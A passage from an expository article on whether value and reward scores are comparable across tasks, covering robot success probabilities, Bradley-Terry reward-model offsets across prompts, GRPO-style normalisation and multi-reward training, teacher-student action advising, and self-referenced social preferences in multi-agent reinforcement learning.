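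The clipping limits the fraction to between −1 and 1. Three candidates with values of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34 get weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do three with values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Motus2 starts with the same definition of value in every task but discards the magnitudes before learning from them. Discarding them makes sense for choosing between movements in one situation.

Bi and colleagues tested it on two tasks with 20 attempts each. The basic policy succeeded in 26 of the 40 attempts (65 per cent). Choosing between candidates raised this to 27 (67.5 per cent), training on the values to 29 (72.5 per cent), and doing both to 30 (75 per cent). The effect of training looks promising, but choosing between candidates alone added only one success, which could easily be luck.

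A direct test across tasks would be simpler for probabilities than for progress. One could collect every moment when a model predicts a 70 per cent chance of success, and count how many of those attempts succeeded in each task. If 70 per cent succeed in laundry but only 40 per cent in coffee-making, the values don't mean the same thing in both tasks. RoboValue's eleven measures don't include this check, and a model could do well on all of them but still fail it.

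### What a common meaning can't settle

Even a perfectly calibrated value describes a policy as well as a state. If the robot in task B stands still with probability one half at each step, it needs six steps on average to cover the last three, so its value is −6, while the robot at the same place in task A has a value of −3. The difference is real, but it comes from the robots' policies, not the corridors. The values that $\pi^*_{0.6}$ learns describe whoever made the recordings, at first human operators and later a mixture of people and earlier versions of the robot. Comparing the tasks themselves would require values for the same policy in both, or for the best policy in each.

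Steps can also differ in duration. The arms that Amin and colleagues used receive 50 commands per second, so three steps take 0.06 seconds, while on a robot that receives 10 commands per second they take 0.3 seconds. Converting steps to seconds solves this problem.

Success has no such conversion, because somebody has to decide what counts as success. In one laundry experiment, Amin and colleagues accepted a T-shirt only if the collar faced up. The same robot on the same shirt would have a higher probability of success under a laxer rule or a longer time limit. Two tasks with a 90 per cent chance of success may therefore differ mainly in how strict their designers were.

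Finally, equal values don't make two successes equally important. When both starting states have a value of −3, the values give a robot with only enough battery for one trip no reason to prefer either corridor. Like normalisation, the new rewards discard any importance that the designer of task B expressed with the 50.

The designer can add back the relative importance of the tasks, and this is easier when values have the same meaning in every task. Suppose the robot would deliver the post with probability 0.9 and the medicine with probability 0.6. It should take the medicine if one medicine delivery is worth more than 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, post deliveries. Setting an exchange rate between the tasks is still difficult, but the designer can compare two deliveries instead of two arbitrary units of reward.

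## Are reward scores comparable across the prompts of a language model?

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to every question a chat assistant might get, so developers collect human judgements of sample answers and train a *reward model* on them. This network takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Each prompt is then a separate task, in which the prompt is the starting state, writing an answer is the behaviour, and the score is the return.

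Tasks A and B had separate reward functions, but a single network scores a language model's answers to every prompt, so the scores appear to share a scale. Suppose a limerick gets 1.8 and an answer to a tax question gets 0.6. The training data determine whether the higher score means that the limerick is the better answer.

### One free number per prompt

Annotators usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns these choices into scores. It is the earlier formula for noisy comparisons, with the reliability β set to 1:

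$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the score. Now add to every score a number $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. The difference in the exponent becomes

$$[r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Adding a number $c(x)$ to the score of every response to a prompt $x$ doesn't change the predicted preferences, because the number cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Training only adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices, and the scores fit equally well whatever function $c$ is added. Choosing $c$ is equivalent to giving each starting state its own potential.

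Statisticians used the Bradley–Terry model to rank players and teams long before language models existed. The model determines scores only up to an added constant. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends fixing this constant by making all the scores sum to zero, which minimises the total variance of the estimates. A single constant doesn't affect comparisons, because it shifts every score equally. But if two leagues never play each other, each has its own constant, and the results can't show which league's champion is better. When annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt is like a separate league. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly argues that if annotators never compare answers from different subject areas, there is no basis for comparing scores between those areas.

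The offset often doesn't matter. A system that writes ten answers to a prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score uses only the order of the scores within that prompt. The offset matters when scores are compared across prompts. Suppose a developer keeps the two highest-scoring of four answers as training data. Two answers to one prompt score 2.0 and 1.0, and two answers to another score 0.5 and −0.5, so the developer keeps both answers to the first prompt. Adding 1.2 to the second prompt's scores makes them 1.7 and 0.7. The developer now keeps one answer to each prompt, although the reward model still predicts the same choices between answers to the same prompt.

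### The unit is annotators' consistency

The Bradley–Terry model does fix a unit, but it is an odd one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, work out what annotators have to be like for the formula to hold. Each answer has a true utility, and each annotator misjudges it by some amount. The difference between an annotator's two errors has to follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with the same spread for every prompt and answer. If $b$ is that spread and $u$ the utility, then

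$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2) = \frac{u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_2)}{b}$$

The spread $b$ is the inverse of the earlier reliability β, so if it varies between prompts, the unit does too.

For example, suppose 98 per cent of annotators prefer the correct spelling of a word to a misspelling, but only 75 per cent prefer the safe dose of a drug to a dangerous one, because many of them don't know the drug. As with the commuters of Tran and colleagues, the gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds, which is about 3.9 for the spelling and 1.1 for the dose. The misspelling therefore lowers the reward by more than three times as much as the dangerous dose does.

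Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order to pick the best one, so any increasing function of the true reward will do, and the gaps between scores needn't be meaningful. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, given one answer at a time, whether that answer won its comparison, and using the classifier's output as the score. In their experiments the classifier generally did better than the Bradley–Terry model, except when fewer than about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. But it doesn't solve the offset problem. When both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, each pair supplies one winner and one loser, so the labels contain no information about which prompts received better answers.

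### Removing the offset makes selection worse

If the offset were only noise, removing it should improve selection across prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tests this by pooling the answers to many prompts, keeping the 30 per cent with the highest scores, and measuring the quality of the kept answers with ratings that don't come from the reward model. It separately reports how well the reward model ranks answers within a prompt.

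The main test uses HelpSteer, a set of answers that human annotators rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. It has 378 prompts with four answers each, and the protocol keeps 454 of these 1,512 answers. A random selection has a mean rating of 2.83, and the best possible selection has 3.73. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters selected answers with mean ratings between 3.20 and 3.33.

To remove the offset, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small language models write twelve more answers to each prompt. They then subtracted the mean score of those twelve from the score of each of the original four answers. This keeps the ranking of answers within each prompt and changes only how scores compare across prompts. All six models selected less helpful answers afterwards.

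| Reward model | Training data | Share of selected answers replaced | Change in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 50% | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 50% | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B | Comparisons | 38% | −0.148 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 31% | −0.150 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 28% | −0.128 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | −0.066 |

The first model lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse as judges, by 0.098 and 0.215 points respectively. On prompts with checkable instructions, such as a required length, the share of selected answers that followed every instruction fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for the six reward models. Five of the six also selected worse news summaries, while ArmoRM's result hardly changed.

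The subtraction makes the selection worse because it treats every prompt's answers as equally good on average. On HelpSteer, it led to the selection of fewer answers from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers and more from the third with the worst-rated. A mediocre answer can displace a good one if the other answers to its prompt are poor and the other answers to the good one's prompt are also good.

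Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also split each model's shortfall from the best possible selection into two parts. Better choices of how many answers to take from each prompt, with the order within each prompt unchanged, could add 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts could then add another 0.04 to 0.06. Nearly all the possible improvement is in comparing answers between prompts, which the usual benchmarks for reward models don't measure.

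### Why a free offset carries information

The results for the three models trained on comparisons are the most surprising in the table. Their training objective did not determine the offset, yet two of them lost the most when it was removed.

The likely explanation is that one network scores all the prompts. Suppose a very simple reward model uses two features:

$$r = -2 \times (\text{errors in the answer}) + w \times (\text{length of the prompt})$$

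Two answers to the same prompt can contain different numbers of errors, so comparisons within prompts can teach the model that each error lowers the score by 2 points. If one prompt's answers contain zero and one errors, and another's contain three and four, the first term gives the first pair 0 and −2 and the second pair −6 and −8. Although the model was never trained on comparisons across prompts, it correctly scores the first pair higher, because an error means the same thing in both places. Konidaris and colleagues relied on the same principle when they transferred values through shared sensors.

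The data can't determine the weight $w$, however, because both answers to a prompt share the prompt's length, so the length term cancels in every comparison. Whatever value $w$ has after training shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt up or down by the same amount. A real offset is probably partly arbitrary and partly due to the quality of the answers.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's measurements are consistent with this. Across HelpSteer's prompts, a model's mean score has a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with the mean human rating, partly because both means cover the same answers. When the two means come from separate halves of each prompt's answers, the correlation is still 0.22 to 0.31, and even two human means from separate halves have a correlation of only 0.38. When the researchers replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond.", the correlation using all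 of each prompt's answers fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The scores' agreement with human ratings therefore seems to come from how well the answers fit their prompts, and not just from how polished they sound.

There is also evidence that part of the variation in scores between prompts is arbitrary. In HelpSteer2, a later collection with different answers and raters, the human ratings hardly vary between prompts after accounting for variation within prompts. Yet differences between prompts account for 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in the six models' scores on its validation set. Many reward models also give lower scores to answers to long prompts, although the human ratings are about the same for long and short prompts.

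A fixed threshold doesn't carry over well between collections either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose a cut-off for each model that kept 30 per cent of the answers in one half of HelpSteer. The same cut-offs kept 26 to 35 per cent in the other half, but 46 to 60 per cent in HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Simple corrections haven't worked so far. When they fitted separate weights for the reference mean and the score's distance from it, the selection improved or worsened by less than 0.02 points. WildReward-8B, whose developers trained it to give comparable scores across prompts, selected answers with a mean rating of 3.24, no better than the other models.

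### Fixing the offset with ratings

Training on ratings can fix the offset, because each rating applies to a single answer. Suppose annotators rate two answers to a prompt 3 and 1, and the reward model scores them 4 and 2. Comparing the two answers reveals no error, since their order and the gap between them are right. But the squared error against the ratings is 1 for each answer, because both scores are too high by 1.

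In general, the mean squared error for a prompt splits into two parts. If $e_j$ is the score of answer $j$ minus its rating, $\bar e$ the average of these errors over the prompt's $n$ answers, $\bar r$ the mean score and $\bar h$ the mean rating, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2 + (\bar r-\bar h)^2$$

The first part concerns differences between answers to the same prompt, and the second concerns only the prompt's level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same reward model on four answers to each of 5,239 prompts. One version used both parts, another gave each prompt the mean rating of another prompt as its target, and the third used only the first part. They trained each version five times and tested it on 1,123 new prompts.

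With 1.7 billion parameters, the version with correct means selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the version with no means, and 0.111 points higher than those selected by the version with shuffled means. With 0.6 billion parameters, the differences were 0.095 and 0.122 points. All four differences were positive in each of the five matched runs. But the version with no means was slightly better at ranking pairs within prompts (76.1 per cent accuracy against 75.3 for correct means at the larger size), so a developer who chose between the two on a standard benchmark would pick the one that selects worse data.

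An improvement of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 4 is small, but it is a fair amount compared with the 0.37 to 0.50 points by which the six released models beat random selection on the validation set. Whether it leads to a better assistant is unknown. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on data selected with and without the offset. Two judges showed no preference between the resulting models, but both were too inconsistent for the experiment to show that the models were equally good.

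As with probabilities of success, putting reward scores on a common scale doesn't make them measure importance. A limerick and some tax advice can both score 4 but differ in value to the people who asked for them.

### Asking annotators to compare across prompts

Developers who prefer comparisons to ratings could collect comparisons across prompts. Sun and colleagues propose showing annotators two different prompts, each with an answer, and asking which answer is better. Adding a prompt-dependent offset $c(x)$ to the rewards then changes the predicted difference by $c(x_1)-c(x_2)$, so the offset no longer cancels. If enough comparisons link the prompts, the only offset left undetermined is a single constant shared by all of them. Riedener similarly derives exchange rates between moral theories from choices that involve both theories.

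Sun and colleagues give a different reason for comparing answers across prompts: the gaps in utility tend to be larger, so annotators label the pairs more accurately. If the answers to a prompt have normally distributed utilities with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1, annotators label about 67.5 per cent of pairs correctly. If the prompts' average utilities also vary, with a variance of 3, two answers from different prompts differ as much as two answers to a single prompt with a variance of 4, and accuracy rises to about 77.8 per cent. They prove that comparisons across prompts never lower the expected accuracy under fairly general assumptions about how utilities vary within a prompt.

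They tested this with six language models and two collections of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, using 40,000 comparisons in each case. They measured a reward model's quality by the improvement it achieved when picking the best of 500 answers to each test prompt. Reward models trained on comparisons across prompts achieved larger improvements. The advantage was greatest when the two answers to a prompt were of similar quality, so that a reward model could learn little from comparing them. It shrank when they paired the best of ten answers with the worst.

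These results are weaker evidence for comparability than they may seem. The annotators were simulated by an existing reward model that scored both answers, with noise added to make some of the choices wrong. The reward model has one scale for all prompts by construction, and its offsets may be partly arbitrary for the reasons above. A person asked whether a limerick is better than some tax advice may have no stable opinion, or may answer according to which topic seems more important. Picking the best of 500 answers to one prompt also doesn't depend on the offset. The experiments therefore show that the new comparisons improve rankings within prompts, but they don't test how comparable the scores are between prompts.

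### Group normalisation discards both scale and offset

Selecting data requires the offset, but a common way of training language models throws it away. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the language model write a group of answers to each prompt. It then compares each answer with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. The group's mean estimates the prompt's value under the current policy, so $r_i-\mu$ estimates an advantage, and GRPO needs no separate value network.

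If every reward $r_i$ for a prompt becomes $a r_i + c$ with a positive $a$, the mean becomes $a\mu+c$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so GRPO's advantage $A_i$ stays the same. The Bradley–Terry offset therefore can't affect training, whether or not it carries information. PopArt also cancels each task's scale, but it tracks one mean and standard deviation for the whole task, while GRPO computes new ones each time it samples responses to a prompt.

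Dividing by the spread has side effects, which are easiest to see with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, the spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and a correct answer gets

$$A = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

For a group of eight this gives:

| Correct answers out of 8 | A correct answer gets | A wrong answer gets | A correct answer, without dividing |
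|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A lone success among eight answers gets an advantage of 2.65, while each of four successes gets 1.00. This difference depends entirely on how the language model currently performs on the prompt, so as the model improves, a correct answer to the same question gets a smaller advantage. (Some versions divide by 7 instead of 8 when they calculate the variance, which turns 2.65 into 2.47 and 1.00 into 0.94.)

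In the last row the advantage is zero because all the rewards are the same. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes this as a waste of computation, since the model learns nothing from prompts that it always or never solves. Its method searches for prompts whose rewards vary. For rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is greatest when half the answers are correct.

Like the training weights in Motus2, these advantages don't show how far apart the original scores were. If two answers' scores differ by only 0.01 and that gap is noise in the reward model, GRPO trains on it as strongly as it would on a large gap.

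A 2025 variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the spread. This gives prompts of medium difficulty relatively more weight, but tasks with larger rewards again produce larger updates.

### Several rewards for one answer

Developers often reward an answer for several things at once, such as being correct and having the right format. If they add up the rewards before normalising, different outcomes can become indistinguishable. Suppose a group has two answers. If the better answer wins only on format, the totals are 0 and 1. If it wins on both format and correctness, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO normalises both pairs to −1 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls this reward collapse.

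*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \frac{r_{1,i}-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + \frac{r_{2,i}-\mu_2}{\sigma_2} + \dots$$

The better answer now gets 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. A final normalisation over the whole batch of prompts keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. *GDPO* reports that its method achieved better correctness and formatting than GRPO in a test on calling software tools.

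In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) train language models without reference answers, using two rewards that come from the model itself. One is the share of the group that reached the same final answer, which ranges from 0 to 1. The other measures how confident the model was in each word, and its range depends on the size of the vocabulary. When they added the two before normalising, confidence dominated the updates by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy fell. Normalising each reward separately fixed the imbalance, but training still broke down after about 240 steps. To prevent this, they also had to restrain the small share of words that was making the model overconfident.

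Separate normalisation also sets the relative weight of the rewards, and this weight changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose that one of eight answers is correct but badly formatted, four are well formatted but wrong, and three are neither. With simple addition, the correct answer and the well-formatted ones have the same total. With GDPO, before the final step, the correct answer gets 2.65 − 1 = 1.65 and each well-formatted one gets 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. A unit of correctness counts as about 1.5 units of format because correctness has the smaller spread. On a prompt where four answers are correct and only one is well formatted, a unit of correctness counts as about 0.66 units of format.

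This applies variance normalisation to each prompt, with the model's own answers as the options. Joarder and colleagues chose equal weights, but their formula allows a developer who cares more about correctness to give it a larger weight. That weight still multiplies a rate that depends on what the model happened to write.

### Several tasks in one training run

When prompts come from tasks with different kinds of reward, GRPO's division by the spread of each prompt's rewards conflates the scale of the task's rewards with the difficulty of the prompt. In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two. They train language models on nine long-document tasks, each with its own measure of success, such as exact match for short facts or overlap in wording for summaries.

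Their method divides by one number per task instead of one per prompt. If a task has $m$ prompts in the batch and prompt $u$ has spread $\sigma_u$, the number is

$$\sigma_{\text{task}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_u \sigma_u^2}$$

The method then gives each prompt a difficulty weight, $w = e^{0.5-\hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is roughly the share of good answers. It multiplies positive advantages by $w$ and divides negative ones by it. This gives more weight to the rare successes on hard prompts and less to the many failures, and does the reverse on easy prompts.

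The table applies this to a task with two prompts. The model answers one prompt correctly in one of eight attempts and the other in four of eight.

| Method | Lone correct answer | One of four correct answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.65 | 1.00 | 2.65 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Task-level spread | 2.06 | 1.18 | 1.75 |
| Task-level spread with difficulty weights | 3.00 | 1.18 | 2.55 |

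Dividing by the task-level spread removes the task's unit and keeps the ratio of the original rewards. The difficulty weights then bring the ratio for successes almost back to GRPO's, but failures on the hard prompt count for less than under GRPO.

Lv and colleagues measured how much the average size of the advantages varied across the nine tasks. The standard deviation divided by the mean was 0.54 for Dr. GRPO, 0.34 for GRPO and 0.18 with the task-level spread, so the method did make the sizes more equal. The effect on performance was modest. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 63.0 over six benchmarks, compared with 62.2 for GRPO. Its score rose from 65.1 to 69.6 on questions that draw on many documents, but fell from 67.5 to 65.5 on a retrieval test. The new training data had a much larger effect, since GRPO on that data had already raised the average from 53.0 to 62.2. The improvement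 also depends on a setting that controls how the method estimates difficulty, and at either extreme the average was lower than with plain GRPO.

Even with equal advantages, the tasks don't have equal influence. Lv and colleagues draw prompts at random from their whole collection, of which 34 per cent are exact-match questions and 0.5 per cent are summaries. The number of examples therefore affects the relative weight of these two tasks more than any difference in the scale of their rewards.

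Su, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *MedGRPO*, rescale the rewards themselves before GRPO normalises them. They train a model to describe medical videos and to locate instruments and events in them. The videos come from eight sources that differ greatly in difficulty. On one, the model's typical score for locating instruments before this training is about 0.5, and on another it is about 0.12. For each combination of source and task, they take the median $m$ of the earlier scores and the range $q$ covered by the middle half of them, and convert a score $x$ into

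$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3(x-m)/q}}$$

A median score always becomes 0.5, and a score one range above the median becomes about 0.95. Two answers with equal rewards are therefore equally good relative to how the earlier model scored on each answer's source. An answer that locates an instrument badly in a hard video can get the same reward as one that locates it well in an easy video.

Without the conversion, training nearly eliminated abilities that the model already had. Its accuracy at judging whether a surgeon had a safe view before cutting fell from 0.894 to 0.020, and its score for locating instruments fell from 0.177 to 0.010. With the conversion, both scores rose instead, to 0.896 and 0.202. Nine of the model's ten scores improved, and only its accuracy at predicting the surgeon's next action fell, from 0.442 to 0.405. That task wasn't among the four that Su and colleagues rewarded.

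They attribute the collapse to sources with larger rewards dominating the training. That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO already cancels any difference in scale or offset between prompts. The curve must help in some other way, possibly by changing the relative sizes of the gaps between scores within a prompt. Suppose four answers score 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.50 on a source where the median is 0.12 and the middle half of the scores spans 0.04.

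| Score | GRPO on the original scores | GRPO after the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.70 | −1.42 |
| 0.12 | −0.58 | −0.40 |
| 0.14 | −0.45 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 1.73 | 1.20 |

The answers are ranked in the same order in both columns, but the third goes from discouraged to encouraged. As Sun and colleagues argue, an increasing function of the reward may be enough to pick the best answer, but replacing the reward with such a function in GRPO can change what the model learns.

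The conversion may also help by putting the parts of a combined reward on one scale. For captions, Su and colleagues average a measure of similarity in meaning with a judge's score from 1 to 5, and without the conversion the judge's score could easily dominate the average. Their experiment removed the conversion from all the rewards at once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

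## What can one agent take from another agent's values?

Two agents that learned separately may share only an environment, whereas a language model's prompts share a single reward model. A beginner could still use the knowledge in an experienced agent's values, but those values can be wrong for the beginner if the two agents differ in reward, policy or discount factor.

If the two tasks' rewards differ only in scale, dividing task B's values by 50 converts them into task A's. No single factor works if the two robots get rewards for different events.

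The policy matters because a value predicts what will happen if the agent keeps acting as the sender does. Suppose corridor A has a narrow ramp that reaches the goal in two steps, while the ordinary way takes four. A skilled robot never falls off the ramp, so its value for the ramp is 0.9 and its value for the ordinary way is 0.729. A beginner falls off half the time, which ends the task without a reward, so its value for the ramp should be only 0.45. If the beginner used the skilled robot's values, it would choose the ramp, which is the worse route for it.

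A different discount factor changes the proportions between values. With γ at 0.5 instead of 0.9, the state three steps from the goal is worth 0.25 instead of 0.81, but the state next to the goal is worth 1 either way, so no single multiplier converts one set of values into the other. The best action can change too. If a robot must choose between a reward of 1 in one step and a reward of 2 in five steps, the later reward is better with γ at 0.9, where it is worth 1.31, but worse with γ at 0.5, where it is worth 0.125.

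### When a teacher should speak up

Many researchers avoid sending values and have an experienced agent, the teacher, tell a student which action to take. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, gave the teacher a limited number of pieces of advice, so it had to save them for states where the choice matters. It measures a state's importance by the gap between its best and worst action values:

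$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The teacher gives advice when the gap $I(s)$ reaches a threshold $t$. The potentials from shaping cancel in $I(s)$, but the reward scale doesn't. If a robot three steps from the goal can only advance or wait, the gap is 0.081 in task A and 4.05 in task B. With a threshold of 1, the teacher gives advice in B but not in A, although waiting is the same mistake in both.

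Torrey and Taylor avoided this problem by tuning the threshold for each teacher. They tried ten thresholds spread over that teacher's range of importance and reported the one that worked best. The best thresholds were between 20 and 250 in the video game Pac-Man and between 120 and 180 in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. These ranges overlap but are on different scales, since a gap of 100 is worth ten food pellets in Pac-Man and 100 time steps in Mountain Car.

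Separate thresholds are enough when each teacher has its own budget. But if one teacher had to divide ten pieces of advice between a student in corridor A and a student in corridor B, its two thresholds would determine how many each student got, and so would act as an exchange rate between the tasks.

Advice carried over well between different kinds of agent. In Pac-Man, agents that perceived the game through one set of features could reach about 2,600 points per game, while agents that used another set could reach about 3,800. The weaker agents could still help the stronger ones learn faster, and the stronger ones then overtook their teachers. This worked only when the teacher saved its advice for states where the student announced a wrong move or the teacher predicted one. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that teacher and student need only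 a common set of actions and a way to communicate.

### Good players and good teachers

A teacher that sends an action instead of a value avoids the problem of reward units, but the action still depends on the teacher's policy and discount factor. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that a teacher's action values are correct only if the student keeps following the teacher's policy. Students who are beginners usually go back to their own policy after one piece of advice. For example, a far-sighted teacher might send a Pac-Man player towards a distant prize, and the player might turn back halfway because it has returned to its own policy.

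They tested this with five teachers whose discount factors ranged from 0.05 to 0.999, and a sixth that used no discounting and instead learned how far rewards exceed their long-run average. Each teacher advised students with five different discount factors, once every four steps. All the agents had the same rewards, so differences in reward scale did not affect the results.

The agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 scored highest when playing alone, averaging 3,634 points, but it wasn't the best teacher. The agent without discounting scored lowest, with 2,493, yet it improved every student it taught and was almost as good a teacher as the agent with γ = 0.999. Matching the teacher's discount factor to the student's didn't guarantee good advice either, since a teacher with γ = 0.2 made a student with the same γ significantly worse.

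The two best teachers had the scores that varied least relative to their averages, and Fachantidis and colleagues suggest that this steadiness is a useful sign of a good teacher. But when they trained 30 more teachers with identical settings, the correlation between this relative variation and the students' scores was only −0.3, so steadiness leaves most of the difference between good and bad teachers unexplained.

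Advice can also fail because the student needs a different policy. *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of robots with two and three arms that must coordinate. In *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning* (2023), a teacher trained in one task advises a student in another. Advice counts as beneficial only if it leads to more reward than the action the student would have chosen.

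### What to send instead of a value

Besides raw values and actions, an agent can send predictions of events, or values whose definition the agents have agreed on. These messages differ in how much the two agents must have in common.

| Message | What sender and receiver must share |
|---|---|
| A raw value, such as 40.5 | Rewards, including their unit, discount factor and policy |
| A ranking of actions | The names of the actions, and enough else for the same action to be best |
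| A prediction of events, such as "a delivery in three steps" | The policy |
| A value with an agreed definition, such as the probability of success | The policy and the definition of success |

A ranking doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, but the receiver can't use it to work out how much reward a mistake would lose. Predictions of events keep that information. Successor features are such predictions, but they already include the sender's discount factor. If the sender instead reports when each event will happen, the receiver can apply its own discount factor as well as its own rewards. A robot that gets 20 for a delivery and has a γ of 0.5 would value a delivery in three steps at 0.5² × 20 = 5.

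Every message in the table still depends on the sender's policy. Even the 100 per cent chance of crossing the ramp, which is correct for the skilled robot, is wrong for the beginner. The receiver has to adopt the sender's policy or learn how its own results differ.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

An agent can also score events that it watches happen to others, without receiving any message. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use this to make agents cooperate. Earlier researchers had given agents *social preferences*, extra terms in their objective that depend on how well others are doing, but these agents had to be told the others' rewards. Here each agent $i$ learns a model $f_i$ of its own reward and applies it to what agent $j$ observed and did:

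$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j')$$

Here $o_j$ and $o_j'$ are $j$'s observations before and after its action $a_j$. The result is the reward that $i$ would have received in $j$'s place. Agent $i$ keeps a running total of these estimates for every other agent and uses the totals to compute its social preference. A benevolent agent gains when the others' average total rises. An inequity-averse agent loses when it is ahead of the others, behind them, or both, depending on its settings.

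They tested this in three games where selfish agents do badly. In Escape Room, three of five agents must pull a lever, for a reward of −1 each, so that the other two can leave and receive 10 each. In Clean Up, apples stop growing unless somebody cleans a river, which brings no reward. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave some uneaten, and agents can fire a beam that reduces its target's reward by 50. The table shows the group's total return, averaged over eight training runs, and the return of the lowest-scoring agent in Clean Up.

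| Agents | Escape Room | Clean Up | Clean Up, poorest agent | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 |
| Benevolent, told the true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 |
| Benevolent, using own estimates | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 |
| Inequity-averse, told the true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 |
| Inequity-averse, using own estimates | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 |

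Agents that never saw each other's rewards cooperated far more than selfish ones in Escape Room and Clean Up. The benevolent ones doubled the harvest in Commons Harvest. In Clean Up, the inequity-averse agents that used their own estimates also shared the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

It's less clear that estimates are better than true rewards for inequity-averse agents, because the agents in the last row also had a *look-ahead*, which the agents that were told the true rewards didn't have. The look-ahead adds $i$'s own value for the position $j$ is in. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, although apples will soon grow for it. The look-ahead doubled the group's return in Clean Up.

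The look-ahead results also show that values are much harder to transfer than rewards. When each agent could see only a small window around itself, its estimates of others' rewards still correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. But inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead harvested nothing in Clean Up, compared with 111 apples without it. Adding the look-ahead to agents that were told the true rewards also reduced their harvest to nothing. Mohamed and colleagues explain that the agent was valuing positions from views it had never learned to value. Rewards are easier to transfer because eating an apple looks much the same anywhere, while a position's value depends on everything that may follow.

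### When an apple is worth 2

In the main experiments, all agents get the same reward for the same event, so their tasks are reward-linked and the estimates can match the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues then raised the reward for an apple from 1 to 2 for two of the five agents in Clean Up. With this change, an agent misjudges the true rewards of any agent that values apples differently.

This did no visible harm. With inequity aversion, the poorest agent got 224 when agents used their own estimates and 117 when they were told the true rewards. With benevolence, the figures were 101 and 1. In every group, including those told the true rewards, the agents that valued apples at 2 ate about as many as the others, so they ended with about twice the return. Since agents that could see the difference didn't act on it, the test can't show whether failing to see it would mislead an agent. Mohamed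 and colleagues suggest repeating the test with agents that are told the true rewards and strongly dislike being ahead.

If apples are an agent's only source of reward, raising their value from 1 to 2 only changes the unit of its reward. With self-reference, this doubles both the agent's own rewards and its estimates of everyone else's, so its best behaviour stays the same. The unit does affect agents that are told the true rewards. If two such agents have each eaten ten apples, one that values each apple at 1 sees a neighbour that values each at 2 as ten points ahead.

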